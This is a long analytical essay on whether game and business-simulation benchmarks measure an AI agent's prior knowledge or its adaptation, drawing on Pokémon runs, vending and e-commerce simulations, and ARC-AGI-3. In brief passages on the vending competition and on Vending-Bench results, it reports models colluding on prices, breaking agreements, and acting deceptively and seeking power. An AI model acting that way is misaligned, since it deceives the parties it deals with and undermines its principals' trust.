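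Correlations also depend on who is in the sample. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so an employer can infer quite a lot from one score. This inference is riskier for models, which can combine strengths and weaknesses in ways that would be bizarre in a person.

### Crystallized and fluid ability

Psychologists who test people treat knowledge as part of intelligence but measure it separately from reasoning. Most modern intelligence tests are based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which distinguishes fluid ability, which people use to solve unfamiliar problems, from crystallized ability, the knowledge they have built up from education and experience. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) explains that the theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning and crystallized knowledge below it, and dozens of narrow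 abilities at the bottom. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) sets out a version of the theory that has 16 broad abilities and lists domain-specific knowledge separately from general knowledge.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) applies the theory to AI. It defines artificial general intelligence as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores it out of 100, with ten points for each of ten components. One component is general knowledge, which covers what most educated people have come across, such as what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete or what the Congress of Vienna was for. Another is "on-the-spot reasoning", which corresponds roughly to fluid ability.

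GPT-4, from 2023, scored 8 out of 10 for general knowledge and 0 for on-the-spot reasoning. A person with that profile is hard to imagine. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 9 and 7, so most of its improvement on these two components was in reasoning. Both models scored 0 for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues mention research showing that many AI capabilities rise together with the amount of computation used in training, so a model that knows more will often reason better too. But that link depends on how developers use the computation, and a developer could weaken it by training a model on a large library of trade manuals.

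Under this scheme, knowledge counts towards an agent's capability, but as a separate component it can contribute only a tenth of the total. Specialist knowledge, such as how wholesalers price soft drinks, earns almost no credit. Hendrycks and colleagues chose this deliberately because they wanted to measure cognitive abilities rather than specialized know-how with economic value. They say that their score does not directly predict automation, so anyone who wants to measure deployable competence needs a different test.

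Their weights don't suit the opposing camp much better. The component for on-the-spot reasoning includes a subtest called "adaptation", where the test-taker must infer an unstated sorting rule from feedback on each attempt. GPT-5 scored zero on it. The subtest is worth one point in a hundred, so a system could score zero on it and still get 99 overall. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable and that a total can hide a crippling weakness, and they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores.

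Hendrycks and colleagues also object to "capability contortions", where a system uses one strength to make up for a weakness elsewhere. For example, developers make up for models' inability to form lasting memories by giving them a very long working memory, which becomes expensive and unreliable on tasks that take days or weeks. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that people who mistake such workarounds for general ability will misjudge when AGI will arrive. This is a fair warning for forecasters, but an employer might not mind the workarounds. A chess master who recognizes a good move instead of searching for it is also replacing one ability with another, and nobody thinks this makes the master worse at chess.

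### Does it matter where success comes from?

Part of the disagreement is about what "capability" means. Philosophers have long debated what it takes for a person to be able to do something, and one old answer is that the person would do it if they tried. Harding and Sharadin adapt this idea to machine learning models. In their account, a model can do a task if, under some background conditions, such as a suitable prompt, it reliably succeeds when it tries. A model counts as trying to do a task when its output is best explained as directed at that task, and they don't assume that it has intentions.

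One proposed check of whether a model is actually doing a task is to vary the input. The output should change when the input changes in a way that matters to the task, and stay the same when the input is only reworded. Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 to everything and then asks for 23 plus 34. The answer is correct, but the model isn't adding, because it will also answer 57 when the user asks for 24 plus 34.

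Harding and Sharadin's main example is a man called Kevin, who sorts genuine Ming vases from forgeries without making a mistake. If he has memorized the right label for every vase in the test, his perfect score is no evidence that he can detect forgeries. An auctioneer who handles only those vases could still sensibly hire him. If he had memorized every Ming vase in existence, they think it would be fair to say that he can detect forgeries.

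So on their account, success that comes from knowledge counts as capability if it would survive changes to the task. An agent that follows a memorized Pokémon walkthrough will get stuck if the designers move the soda to a different shop, while one that knows the conventions of the genre will probably look for it. A shop agent's textbook knowledge of pricing also counts if the agent changes its prices sensibly when its costs change. Most leaked answers don't count, because they don't work on new questions.

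The account can't settle the dispute alone, because somebody still has to decide which changes to the task are relevant. Harding and Sharadin suggest using changes that could occur where the model will be deployed. By that standard, an agent might be able to run vending machines in one well-documented city but not a business in general.

### When the knowledge runs out

Counting knowledge as capability is risky because an agent may do excellent work in familiar situations and then fail without warning in one that nobody has written about. Expert systems failed this way, and *ARC-AGI-3* describes a similar problem in machine learning. A model that has memorized features of its training examples can do well throughout development and then perform poorly after deployment, often to its developers' surprise. Test scores won't reveal the problem if the test cases resemble the training data.

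Knowledge can mislead human experts as well. Bilalic and colleagues (2008) gave chess players problems with a familiar solution and a better, less familiar one. The familiar solution stopped even experts from finding the better one, and reduced their performance to that of players about three standard deviations weaker. But the more expert the players were, the less this happened, which suggests that greater expertise makes people less rigid, at least in chess.

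Human experts also often notice when they are out of their depth. The master in Chase and Simon's experiment complained that some positions looked "unreasonable" and that he couldn't get the sense of others. Someone who notices this can slow down or ask for help. Models have been worse at noticing. In the tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 scored 0 out of 4 for avoiding hallucinations (false statements presented as fact).

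Language models know far more than expert systems did, so they reach the limits of their knowledge less often, and they have general knowledge to fall back on when they do. Reasoning models can also adapt to some extent. These advantages make sudden failures rarer, which may be enough for an agent whose work a person checks every day. They are less reassuring for an agent that works alone. Suppose an agent handles every documented situation correctly and every undocumented one badly, and that one task in a hundred is undocumented. It would score about 99% on a representative test of single tasks, but its chance of completing a hundred unsupervised tasks without a serious mistake would be only about 37%. The agent would be far safer if it could recognize an undocumented task and ask somebody about it, but the 99% score would not show whether it could.

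This is a reason to test knowledgeable agents near the limits of what they know. The damaged milling machine from 1987 would still make a good test item. An agent needs some knowledge of machining to understand the problem, but a manual is unlikely to cover which jobs are still safe on a machine with a hole in its base plate.

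## How much do game scores depend on what the model has read?

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it announced that the model had finished Pokémon FireRed, a remake of one of the first Pokémon games, using only screenshots. Qingze Hu, a hobbyist and Pokémon fan, tried to reproduce this in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* (2026). Hu wrote a harness that showed the model one screenshot per turn, along with the model's own notes, and let it press the console's buttons. The model had no map or other information about the state of the game. In July 2026, it won its first gym badge on turn 1,785, at a cost of $65.40.

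Hu then read the model's reasoning. At turn 78, Fable 5 had written in its notes that it should pick up "Oak's Parcel" at a shop in the next city. The item had not yet appeared on the screen, and the model didn't receive it until 141 turns later. Hu was using a Chinese fan translation of the game, but the notes used the official English names. Hu's instructions had also told the model not to rely on its memory of Pokémon games, so a prompt evidently can't stop the model from using this kind of knowledge.

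The parcel is strong evidence that the model was drawing on what it had read. To measure how much this helped its score, Hu needed a game the model hadn't read about.

### FireRed against a fan-made game

*The Brave Wanderer* (Hu, 2026) describes a run about a month later with the same model and harness on Pokémon Team Rocket Edition, a fan-made game in which the player joins the villains. Hu considers this game essentially absent from the model's training data. Both runs stopped after 2,000 actions.

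| | FireRed | Fan-made game |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | First gym badge, then partway along the next route | Middle of the first mission |
| Time a person would need to get as far (Hu's estimate) | 2.5–3 hours | 40–60 minutes |
| Running time | 6 h 45 min | 8 h 43 min |
| Cost | $73.50 | $113.44 |
| Output tokens (chunks of text the model wrote) | 513,000 | 921,000 |
| Times the model wrote "blocked" | 264 | 905 |
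| Records of repeated dialogue | 6 | 34 |
| Updates to its notes | 68 | 66 |

Fable 5 got about a third as far in the fan-made game as in FireRed, measured by how long a human would take to make the same progress, and each hour of that progress cost about five times as much. Hu also estimates that it finished 10% of FireRed's main story and 1% of the fan-made game's. This gap is tenfold rather than threefold mostly because the fan-made game is much longer, so human playing time is the better measure.

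The model still learned the menus and the battle system, and after losing a fight against another recruit, it wrote a plan for the rematch and won. It mainly struggled to find its way around. At turn 456 it stood in front of a Pokémon Center, one of the series' healing centres, and walked on. When a character gave it a task at that building more than a thousand turns later, it went back to its base instead. In its last notes, it was still guessing where the building was. Hu concludes that the model's weak point is turning screenshots into a mental map. If so, the FireRed run partly hid this weakness, because a player who already knows the route needs a map less.

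The threefold figure is not very reliable. Hu ran each game only once, and runs of the same model can differ that much by chance, as Claude Sonnet 4.5's did in Karten and colleagues' tests on Pokémon Emerald. Hu also did the analysis alone, and some of the measures are crude. For example, the "blocked" count is the number of times the model wrote that word, not the number of real collisions. The count was 3.4 times as high in the fan-made game, but the model also wrote 80% more text there, so the word was only about 1.9 times as common relative to the amount of text.

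The biggest problem is that the two games have different maps. Hu says the maze in the fan-made game's first building is much harder than FireRed's opening town. In another of Hu's runs, on the official game Pokémon Crystal, the same model and harness spent 763 turns failing to get past one early road, despite starting over several times. The model had correctly worked out that it could jump down the ledges there but not climb them. Hu blames the model's weaker memory of Crystal. That may be right, but Crystal is famous and has plenty of guides, so one awkward stretch of map can evidently stop Fable 5 even in a documented game.

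The comparison could also understate the value of prior knowledge. The fan-made game runs on FireRed's engine, with the same kinds of battles and menus, and the player's base is a building from FireRed. The model recalled that the original building had doors with passwords. The walkthrough no longer applied in the changed game, but the conventions of the genre and much of the knowledge of how Pokémon works still did.

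Hu has announced a better experiment, in which the model will play official FireRed with a rearranged map but the same graphics and engine. This would still not show how the model plays with no knowledge, because its memory of the old map would mislead it. A bad result would reflect both the loss of useful knowledge and the harm done by false knowledge.

### The same pattern with another model

*GameBoyWorlds* (Ashok, Shen and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with Gemini 3.6 Flash and a more elaborate harness. After seeing the first frame of Pokémon Red, the agent set itself the goal of triggering Professor Oak's scene by trying to walk out of town. Within 100 rounds of its loop, it had chosen its first Pokémon, beaten its rival and reached the next city. In Pokémon Brown, a fan-made game with little documentation, it wandered in and out of houses for its first 100 steps and then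 got stuck in a loop. It never tried to leave the starting town and never got a first Pokémon. In a second pair of games, the agent got its first Pokémon quickly in Crystal but never got one in the fan-made Pokémon Prism.

The maps also differ, since in Brown the player has to walk to a neighbouring town to get a Pokémon, while in Red the professor appears as soon as the player tries to leave town. Even so, a child who had talked to everybody in town would probably try the road out eventually, so the agent failed partly because it didn't explore enough. Its knowledge of Pokémon games may even have held it back, because the official ones usually provide the first Pokémon close to home.

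Knowledge wasn't enough in Pokémon Red either. The agent knew it had to return the parcel to the professor, but in the laboratory its memory of its progress failed, and it kept trying to choose a second starting Pokémon.

### What a familiarity quiz can show

An easier way to check for prior knowledge is to ask the model questions about the game. In *Empowering LLMs with Parameterized Skills for Adversarial Long-Horizon Planning*, Cui, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave eight models from 2024 five questions on StarCraft II, a very popular strategy game, and five on MicroRTS, a simple one used mostly by researchers. The questions covered facts such as a unit's hit points or build cost.

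The models answered about 80% of the StarCraft II questions correctly on average. On MicroRTS, six of the eight models got none of the five questions right, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet got all five. The paper gives the MicroRTS average as 0.15%, which must be a mistake, because one perfect score among eight models makes the average at least 12.5%. The intended figure is almost certainly 15%, which would be the average if the remaining model got one question right.

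The models then played MicroRTS against each other. Sonnet, the only one that had answered the quiz correctly, came sixth of eight and won 29% of its matches. GPT-4o, which had answered at most one question correctly, came first with 84%. Sonnet's prior knowledge probably gave it no advantage because Cui and colleagues put a game manual with the same information in every model's prompt. For instance, the manual included the answer to the first quiz question, which was how long it takes to build a base.

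A correct answer to an obscure question about a game is good evidence that the training data covered the game. It is much weaker evidence of how well the model will play, particularly if the question is about a number that a player can look up. A model that answers incorrectly may still have learned something useful from similar games. For example, a model whose training data never mentioned MicroRTS may have learned from StarCraft II that it should gather resources before building an army.

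Quizzes are more useful when they test knowledge a player would otherwise have to discover. Ashok and colleagues tested models on how to progress through each game. Frontier models recovered nearly all the steps for Pokémon Red and Crystal, but less than 30% for the two fan-made games. GPT-5, for example, correctly stated that the drink for the thirsty guards comes from a vending machine on the roof of a department store. That information could save an agent hours of searching, but the quiz doesn't measure how many hours or whether the agent could find the roof.

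Scoring answers only as right or wrong can also miss partial knowledge. When Hu ran FireRed with Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model than Fable 5, the model correctly predicted that it would have to choose a starting Pokémon, but the three it named from memory were all from other games in the series.

### Knowing what to do and doing it

Researchers use the term "knowing-doing gap" for a failure to act on what one knows. GPT-4o's lapse in *FlashAdventure* is an example, but a single case from a model released in 2024 is weak evidence of how common the gap is.

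Another experiment on the same benchmark is more informative because it changed what the agent knew while keeping the game the same. The researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, hints from a full walkthrough whenever it stopped making progress. In a Sherlock Holmes mystery, the agent reached one milestone in 1,000 turns without hints and every milestone in 758 turns with them. In an escape-room game that required it to recognize complicated patterns, it failed to reach the first milestone even with hints every 50 turns.

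These hints were accurate and arrived when the agent needed them, which makes them better than anything a model is likely to remember. The experiment therefore gives a rough upper limit on how much walkthrough knowledge could help that agent. The limit was nearly the whole score in one game and zero in the other. The difference seems to depend on whether the agent was stuck because it didn't know the next step or because it couldn't carry it out.

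Results on short tasks support the same conclusion. Ashok and colleagues also tested models on 500 brief tasks across ten Game Boy games, telling the agent exactly what to do, such as "Fish for a Pokémon". The best model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, completed only 49%. The models often misjudged where things were on the screen, and many failed to walk up to a character and start a conversation. A walkthrough doesn't help much with these problems. Gemma 4 31B, a smaller open model, completed 39% of the tasks in Pokémon Red, one of the best-documented games, and 72% in Bomberman Pocket. Being well documented clearly didn't make Red easy, though the tasks in the two games weren't matched for difficulty.

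Some knowledge made Gemma worse at the tasks. Ashok and colleagues had a program explore the training games, used a model to write a guide from what it found, and gave Gemma the guide during the tasks. Gemma's success rate rose from 72% to 88% in Bomberman Pocket but fell by more than a quarter in a detective game called Deja Vu. The average over all ten games rose only from 40.7% to 41.5%.

### When the model remembers a different game

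Knowledge from training can mislead in the same way. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing LLM Reasoning Processes with Strategic Games*, built AdvGameBench, a benchmark of altered versions of popular types of strategy game, so that models couldn't rely on memorized strategies. One was a tower-defence game, in which the player places units to stop attackers from crossing a field. The defending units were called soldiers in the rules, but several of the 12 models, which dated from 2024 and 2025, kept writing about a "peashooter", a unit from Plants vs. Zombies.

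Yuan and colleagues redesigned the game to remove the wording that had prompted the mistake. They don't report how many losses it caused, but there could have been many, because a plan that broke the rules automatically lost the match. The case shows that a model's memory of a famous game can interfere with how it plays a new one, even when the rules are in the prompt.

Hu saw a more obvious error in a 35-billion-parameter open model from Alibaba. While playing Pokémon Crystal, it described its location as Professor Oak's laboratory in Pallet Town, where Pokémon Red begins. An agent that is wrong about which town it is in will probably do worse than one that doesn't know.

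### When memory changes the ranking

Evaluators could still use game scores to compare models if every model remembered the game equally well. *lmgame-Bench* provides some evidence that these comparisons can be unreliable. It tested 13 leading models from early 2025 on games including Ace Attorney, in which the player is a defence lawyer who catches witnesses contradicting the evidence. Fans have put transcripts of the game online, and models whose text was closer to those transcripts tended to play better.

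The developers then masked the names, paraphrased the text and required the models to reason about their answers. The correlation disappeared, and the models' ranking now matched judgments of how well they reasoned. This suggests that the earlier ranking depended partly on memory. But the developers made all three changes together, and requiring the models to reason could have changed the ranking on its own.

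In Super Mario Bros., by contrast, models that were better at ordering shuffled frames of the first level didn't reliably get further in the game. That makes sense, because a player who remembers a pit still has to time the jump, whereas in Ace Attorney remembering which piece of evidence contradicts a witness is the solution.

### Separating knowledge from planning

In *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark*, Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much knowledge and planning each contribute to game scores. In their game, a model starts on one Wikipedia page and has 30 steps to reach another by following links, for example from "Banana" to "Ferrari". At each step it sees only the titles of up to 50 links, so it has to know or guess where they lead. To measure knowledge separately, the researchers gave each model 1,000 pairs of pages and asked whether the first linked directly to the second.

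For models without special training in reasoning, this quiz predicted success in the game fairly well. Reasoning models with similar quiz scores succeeded up to 20 percentage points more often, except for GPT-5 mini. Ziomek and colleagues think the extra success comes from better planning, and that once a model knows enough, planning matters more than further knowledge. Their explanation is plausible, but thinking for longer might also help a model recall more of what it knows. They also point out that judging whether one page links to another is a different task from coming up with pages that might lead to the target.

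The tested models, the latest of which date from early 2026, know a great deal about the subjects on Wikipedia, and the best of them won over 90% of the games that needed only three or four clicks. When the shortest route took seven or eight clicks, the best model, Gemini 3.1, won 29%. Its predecessor, Gemini 3, revisited at least one page in 86% of these hard games and won only a tenth of those, but it won every hard game in which it didn't revisit a page. Revisiting pages is partly a symptom of being lost, so it can't explain all of the failures. Still, in the games the researchers read through, the models nearly always noticed that they were repeating themselves and often carried on anyway, which more knowledge of Wikipedia wouldn't obviously fix.

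Training can improve this kind of play, but the gains are limited. Ziomek and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model from 2024, to pick the link closest to the target. Its success rate on easy games rose from 22.5% to 67.5%, but it still won none of the hard ones. *lmgame-Bench* reports that training the same model on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, also made it better at a simplified Tetris and at planning how to stack blocks, but not at school mathematics. Those games have few facts to memorize, so some of what improves a game score must be skill that carries over to other tasks.

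### How large is the effect?

Knowing a game usually raises an agent's score, and for leading models in 2026 the effect can be large. The best available estimate for Pokémon is a threefold difference in progress, but it comes from two runs on two different maps, so the true figure could easily be much smaller or larger. The Sherlock Holmes and escape-room results also make it unlikely that the effect is the same size in every game. An evaluator therefore can't work out how an agent would have scored in an unfamiliar game by applying a standard discount to its FireRed score.

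The evidence is more consistent about where the knowledge helps. The agent uses it to decide where to go next, so it helps most when the agent can already control its character but explores badly. This would explain why GPT-4o benefited so little from what it knew in 2025, while Fable 5 got through the opening of FireRed on screenshots alone. Walkthrough knowledge could therefore become more useful as models get better at carrying out instructions, and then less useful if they learn to explore as well as people do.

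A good score in a famous game probably overstates how quickly the same agent would get through an equally difficult game that nobody has written about. The size of the overstatement will remain a guess until somebody tests one agent repeatedly on familiar and altered versions of the same game, with and without a guide.

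## What knowledge do simulated businesses reward?

Most simulated businesses have no walkthrough, but language models are trained on a lot of text about running real ones. Vending-Bench 2, built by the AI testing company Andon Labs, shows which parts of the job that text could help with and which parts it doesn't cover.

### A year with a vending machine

Vending-Bench 2 keeps the original test's $500 starting balance and $2 daily fee, but runs for a full simulated year. The agent searches the internet for suppliers and bargains with them by email. When goods arrive, it moves them from storage into the machine and sets prices. An agent that misses the fee for ten days goes bankrupt. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The agent can keep only about 69,000 tokens of that history in context, so it needs its note and reminder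 tools. Some suppliers are dishonest, some deliveries never arrive, and some customers demand refunds.

The same summary lists final balances, averaged over five runs, of $7,204 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and $6,144 for GPT-5.4. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) reports about $5,700 for Claude Fable 5. According to Epoch AI, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach roughly $63,000, or a profit of about $171 a day. All three models' balances were around a tenth of that estimate. But the estimate isn't based on a human player's actual score. Andon Labs also designed the simulation, so the strategy behind its estimate may rely on facts that a newcomer would spend weeks finding out.

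Models have reached higher balances in a version where several of them run competing vending machines and can email each other. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports an average of $11,182 for Claude Opus 5. These scores aren't comparable with the solo ones, partly because the agents began coordinating their prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it.

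### Knowledge of the trade and facts of the simulation

Two kinds of knowledge pay in these tests. An agent can bring general business knowledge with it, such as typical markups. Other facts exist only inside the simulation, and the agent has to discover them, much as a new employee has to pick up local knowledge. Most parts of the test reward both:

| Part of the test | What an agent can know beforehand | What it has to find out |
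|---|---|---|
| Choosing suppliers | Common scams and signs of an unreasonable quote | Which supplier cheats |
| Bargaining | A first quote usually leaves room for a lower price | How low this supplier will go |
| Pricing | Typical markups, and that higher prices usually sell less | How strongly these customers react to price |
| Timing | Demand changes with the season, the weekday and the weather | How large each change is |

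*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated online shop in which GPT-5.6 Sol priced 50 products with a formula before it had made any sales. It charged 1.7 times the cost or the cost plus 6 yuan, whichever was higher, and rounded up to a price ending in 0.9. Since it had no sales figures, the formula must have come from knowledge it gained in training. The markup was useful, but the rounding probably wasn't. Real shops use such endings because they supposedly make prices seem lower, but demand in this simulation depends on how the price compares with a reference price, and the last digit has no effect of its own.

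General knowledge can also be wrong inside a simulation. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) simulates some product categories in which demand falls when the price moves either above or below the reference price. An agent that follows the textbook and cuts prices below that level to sell more will sell less. In one MerchantBench run, Claude Opus 4.8 cut its range from 47 products to three because it decided that removing weak products would send more customers to the rest. That reasoning might be sensible in a real shop, but in the simulation demand for each product was independent of the others.

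### Bargaining over repeated orders

E-Commerce Bench separates the two kinds of knowledge better than the other tests. An agent starts with ¥100,000 and runs up to four online shops for a year, buying from 576 suppliers, of whom 152 are dishonest. A program with fixed rules sets the price each supplier will accept, and a language model only puts it into words. In Vending-Bench, a language model plays the supplier, and the agent can sway its decisions. Chen and colleagues complain that such a supplier may reward an agent for making unrealistic promises, a skill of little use with human wholesalers.

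In one example, a supplier asks ¥149.81 for an item that resells for ¥199.75, but has a secret minimum of ¥101.27. An agent that accepts the first quote gets about half of the available ¥98.48 profit. The 18 models Fan and colleagues tested captured 60% to 81% of the available profit on average, so all of them gained something by bargaining, which requires only general knowledge.

An agent that reorders an item from a supplier knows the best price it has already won there. Fan and colleagues tested whether agents used this knowledge by comparing the prices each agent paid over time with random reshufflings of the same prices. If an agent learns, its later prices should be lower than a reshuffle would give. Across 8,647 repeat orders from honest suppliers, only Qwen3.8-Max-Preview and Gemini 3.5 Flash beat their own reshuffled prices. Claude Opus 4.7 was the best bargainer but failed this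 test. The Qwen team at Alibaba built both the benchmark and the model that did best on it, so it would be good for another group to repeat the result.

The scams show a similar split. Suppliers who charge a bogus membership fee collected only three payments in 90 runs, perhaps because the trick is familiar from warnings online. Over half of the money paid to dishonest suppliers went to those who shipped defective goods. These suppliers look ordinary until the goods arrive, so an agent has to learn from experience which ones to avoid. Most didn't, and for 17 of the 18 models, dishonest suppliers took a larger share of completed negotiations late in the year than early on.

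This pattern could mean that the models have general knowledge but can't learn local facts, or that they forget the local facts they find. Forgetting is possible because the harness deletes old messages when the agent's context fills up, and only 2.1% of the agents' actions involved their saved notes. Fan and colleagues say that their results can't separate the two explanations.

The leaderboard includes no human players. The researchers took one precaution against prior knowledge by inventing names for the sales promotions, because a model that recognized China's largest shopping festival could set prices from memory. They don't report a comparison with the real names, so the size of the effect is unknown.

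### Beginners who beat the models

For MerchantBench, Shi and colleagues recruited three people who had never run an online shop, and each played one simulated year over five days. The shop holds no stock and orders each item from a supplier after a customer buys it. The participants each started with ¥2,000 in cash and a ¥1,000 deposit, and finished with ¥217,610 on average. The best combination of model and harness, Qwen3.7-Max with Hermes, averaged ¥59,460, or 27.3% of the human figure.

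Three people are a small sample, but the gap is large and hard to explain by the models' lack of business knowledge. The beginners had some relevant knowledge, since anyone who shops knows roughly what people buy before a holiday. The simulation also supplied a daily market report, based on real data, which reduced the advantage of knowing the trade. The report for June 10 suggested gifts for Father's Day and showed that searches for neck fans had risen by 142% in a week.

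The people seem to have won by continuing to work and changing their products with the season. They averaged 8,311 actions in the year, compared with 1,366 for the best model combination. In June, their typical product was only slightly more popular than the middle of the catalogue, but by December it was in the top fifth. Some agents mostly stopped working. In one run, Kimi K2.6 decided on day 104 that the shop couldn't recover, and then did nothing in 355 of the remaining 523 decision periods. But taking many actions wasn't enough, since GPT-5.6 Sol took 7,257 with a simpler harness and finished with only ¥40,890.

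Shi and colleagues suggest that a loss of coherence may contribute to the gap. They didn't vary what the agents knew about business, so they can't say how much knowledge contributed, but they did vary the harness. Qwen3.7-Max averaged ¥20,660 with the simpler harness and nearly three times as much with Hermes, which adds tools for planning, memory and running code. Its results with Hermes varied widely over three runs, but across all eight models Hermes raised final assets by 53%. Each model's training was the same with both harnesses, so these scores can differ greatly without any difference in prior knowledge.

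### A simple program with inside information

In CEO-Bench, the agent runs a software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million and no customers. It sets prices, buys advertising and pays for product development, while competitors keep raising customers' expectations. Each of the 26 customer groups responds differently to each advertising channel. The agent can't see these response rates and has to estimate them from its sales records.

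Chen and colleagues tested no human players, but they compared the models with a simple program that follows fixed rules. The program finished with $15.8 million. Claude Fable 5 had the best run of any model, finishing with $12.6 million, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with $11.3 million. Most models lost money even in their best run.

The comparison was unfair to the models. The program looked up the best advertising channel for its customers in the simulator's own table, so it could buy ads there without doing any market research. Chen and colleagues also chose its settings by trying 24 combinations under the same random seed that the models faced. The program is close to a business version of Chollet's lookup table, and its success suggests that facts about the simulation can help more than a frontier model's ability to reason about it.

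The stronger models discovered some of these facts for themselves. Spending at random would put 20% of the advertising budget for each group on its best channel. Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 put a larger share there, while three weak models put a smaller one. An agent can't get these response rates from a business textbook, so a good score here seems to depend partly on adaptation, although the comparison covers only five models.

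Chen and colleagues also cut the simulation to 50 days to reduce the demands on long-term planning. Every model they tested still lost money, which they take as a sign that models are weak at coordinating a business even over a short period. But investments pay off slowly in this simulation. In its best full run, Fable 5 was down to about $626,000 on day 30 and made millions only much later. Fifty days may be too short for a good strategy to make a profit. The experiment also didn't change what the models knew.

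### Does business knowledge contaminate the scores?

None of these benchmarks has isolated the effect of prior business knowledge. Their designers varied the harness, the length of the run and the strength of competitors, but didn't compare agents that differed only in what they knew about the business. Any figure for how much of a vending score comes from training is therefore a guess.

Contamination is still a weaker objection here than it is for Pokémon. A book on retail, unlike a Pokémon guide, doesn't contain the answers, such as which simulated supplier ships broken goods. For an employer, knowing about markups and scams is part of the job, and job knowledge helps predict performance in human hiring. Somebody who wants to measure adaptation has more reason to object, because a model could earn a decent profit by following standard advice and learn very little during the year. For that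 purpose, the repeat orders in E-Commerce Bench are a better measure than the final balances. GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most on that benchmark, ¥1.43 million, although 18% of its spending went to dishonest suppliers. Claude Opus 4.7 bargained best and lost almost nothing to fraud, yet finished with ¥259,000.

Knowledge of the simulation itself is a more serious problem. Fan and colleagues have published their code, and the same 152 suppliers cheat in every run. A future model trained on that code, or on records of earlier runs, could avoid those suppliers from the start. Neither side of the dispute wants to count such a leaked answer as capability. Chen and colleagues have also released records of their agents' actions, and their fixed-rule program gives an idea of how valuable such information could be. Vending-Bench 2 isn't open source, which makes leaks less likely but the test harder for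 outsiders to check.

### When a newer model earns less

Newer models haven't always beaten older ones on Vending-Bench 2. They usually should if these scores mostly measured knowledge, since newer models tend to know more. Fable 5 scored $5,700, below the older Sonnet 4.6's $7,204, and Distill Intelligence, a site that tracks AI companies, also says Fable 5 underperformed in Andon Labs' tests. Claude Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7, and Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 lists poor robustness against adversarial agents as one reason.

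These reversals are evidence against the strong claim that the final balance is mainly a test of knowledge, but they don't show that knowledge is unimportant. A model can know more about business than its predecessor and still earn less because it trusts the wrong supplier, or because it behaves better. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes deceptive and power-seeking behaviour by Opus 4.7 and calls Opus 4.8 a step in the right direction. Honesty may have cost Opus 4.8 some money, but it is a less convincing explanation for Fable 5's result, because Andon Labs considers that model a step back towards the earlier ones.

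Fable 5's weak result on Vending-Bench 2 also doesn't carry over to the other simulations. In CEO-Bench, its best run ended with $12.6 million and Opus 4.7's with about $71,000. In E-Commerce Bench, it averaged ¥805,000, roughly three times as much as Opus 4.7. Since Fable 5 knew enough to run a software company and four online shops, its result on Vending-Bench 2 probably reflects a weakness other than missing business knowledge, such as how it deals with suppliers who lie to it.

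## How do agents perform when there is nothing to recall?

Models can still draw on prior knowledge in all of the simulated businesses, and even in the fan-made Pokémon game, which kept most of the series' conventions. The surest way to rule out recall is to invent something nobody has written about. The ARC Prize Foundation did this with ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 new games released in March 2026.

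The early results favoured those who would subtract prior knowledge from an agent's score. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had finished Pokémon FireRed from screenshots alone and solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, yet it scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. This contrast puzzled OpenAI's researchers, according to the company's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Four months later, a newer OpenAI model scored 100%. The rise could have come from better adaptation, better memory during the test, or practice on similar games.

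### How the games work

At each turn, the agent receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press one of up to five keys, undo its last move or select a cell. It is told that it is playing a game and should try to win, but not what the keys do or what counts as winning.

Each game has several levels. The first is easy and shows how the controls work, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far. To check that two games are different enough, *ARC-AGI-3* looks at whether one program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions. It also aims for random play to beat a level at most once in 10,000 tries, although some opening levels are easier than that.

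Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept only games that at least two of them finished. ARC Prize's launch statement, *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), summarized this as "Humans score 100%". That is true of people collectively, but a typical person would score much less. OpenAI estimated from play logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. The company had a reason to prefer a low figure, but the estimate is believable because only two of the ten testers had to finish a game for it to be kept.

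The score depends on how few moves the agent needs:

Level score = (human moves / agent's moves)²

The human figure is roughly the median number of moves among people who completed that level. An agent that takes twice as many moves scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would score 1%, although testers normally stop an agent at five times the human figure. Later levels count for more, and an agent gets only a little extra credit for using fewer moves than the human figure. Thinking between moves does not affect the score. The number of moves is a practical substitute for the experience a system needs to acquire a skill, which is one term in Chollet's definition of intelligence.

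The score squares the ratio of human moves to agent moves, so an agent that finished every level with 1.8 times as many moves as people would score about 31%, even though it won every game.

### From under 1% to 100%

Four leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5% at launch. The table gives scores on the hidden "semi-private" games, which the foundation uses to test companies' models. It combines the dated scores in ARC Prize's *Results* with figures for the standard harness from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and a news report by Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

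| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | With the provider's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
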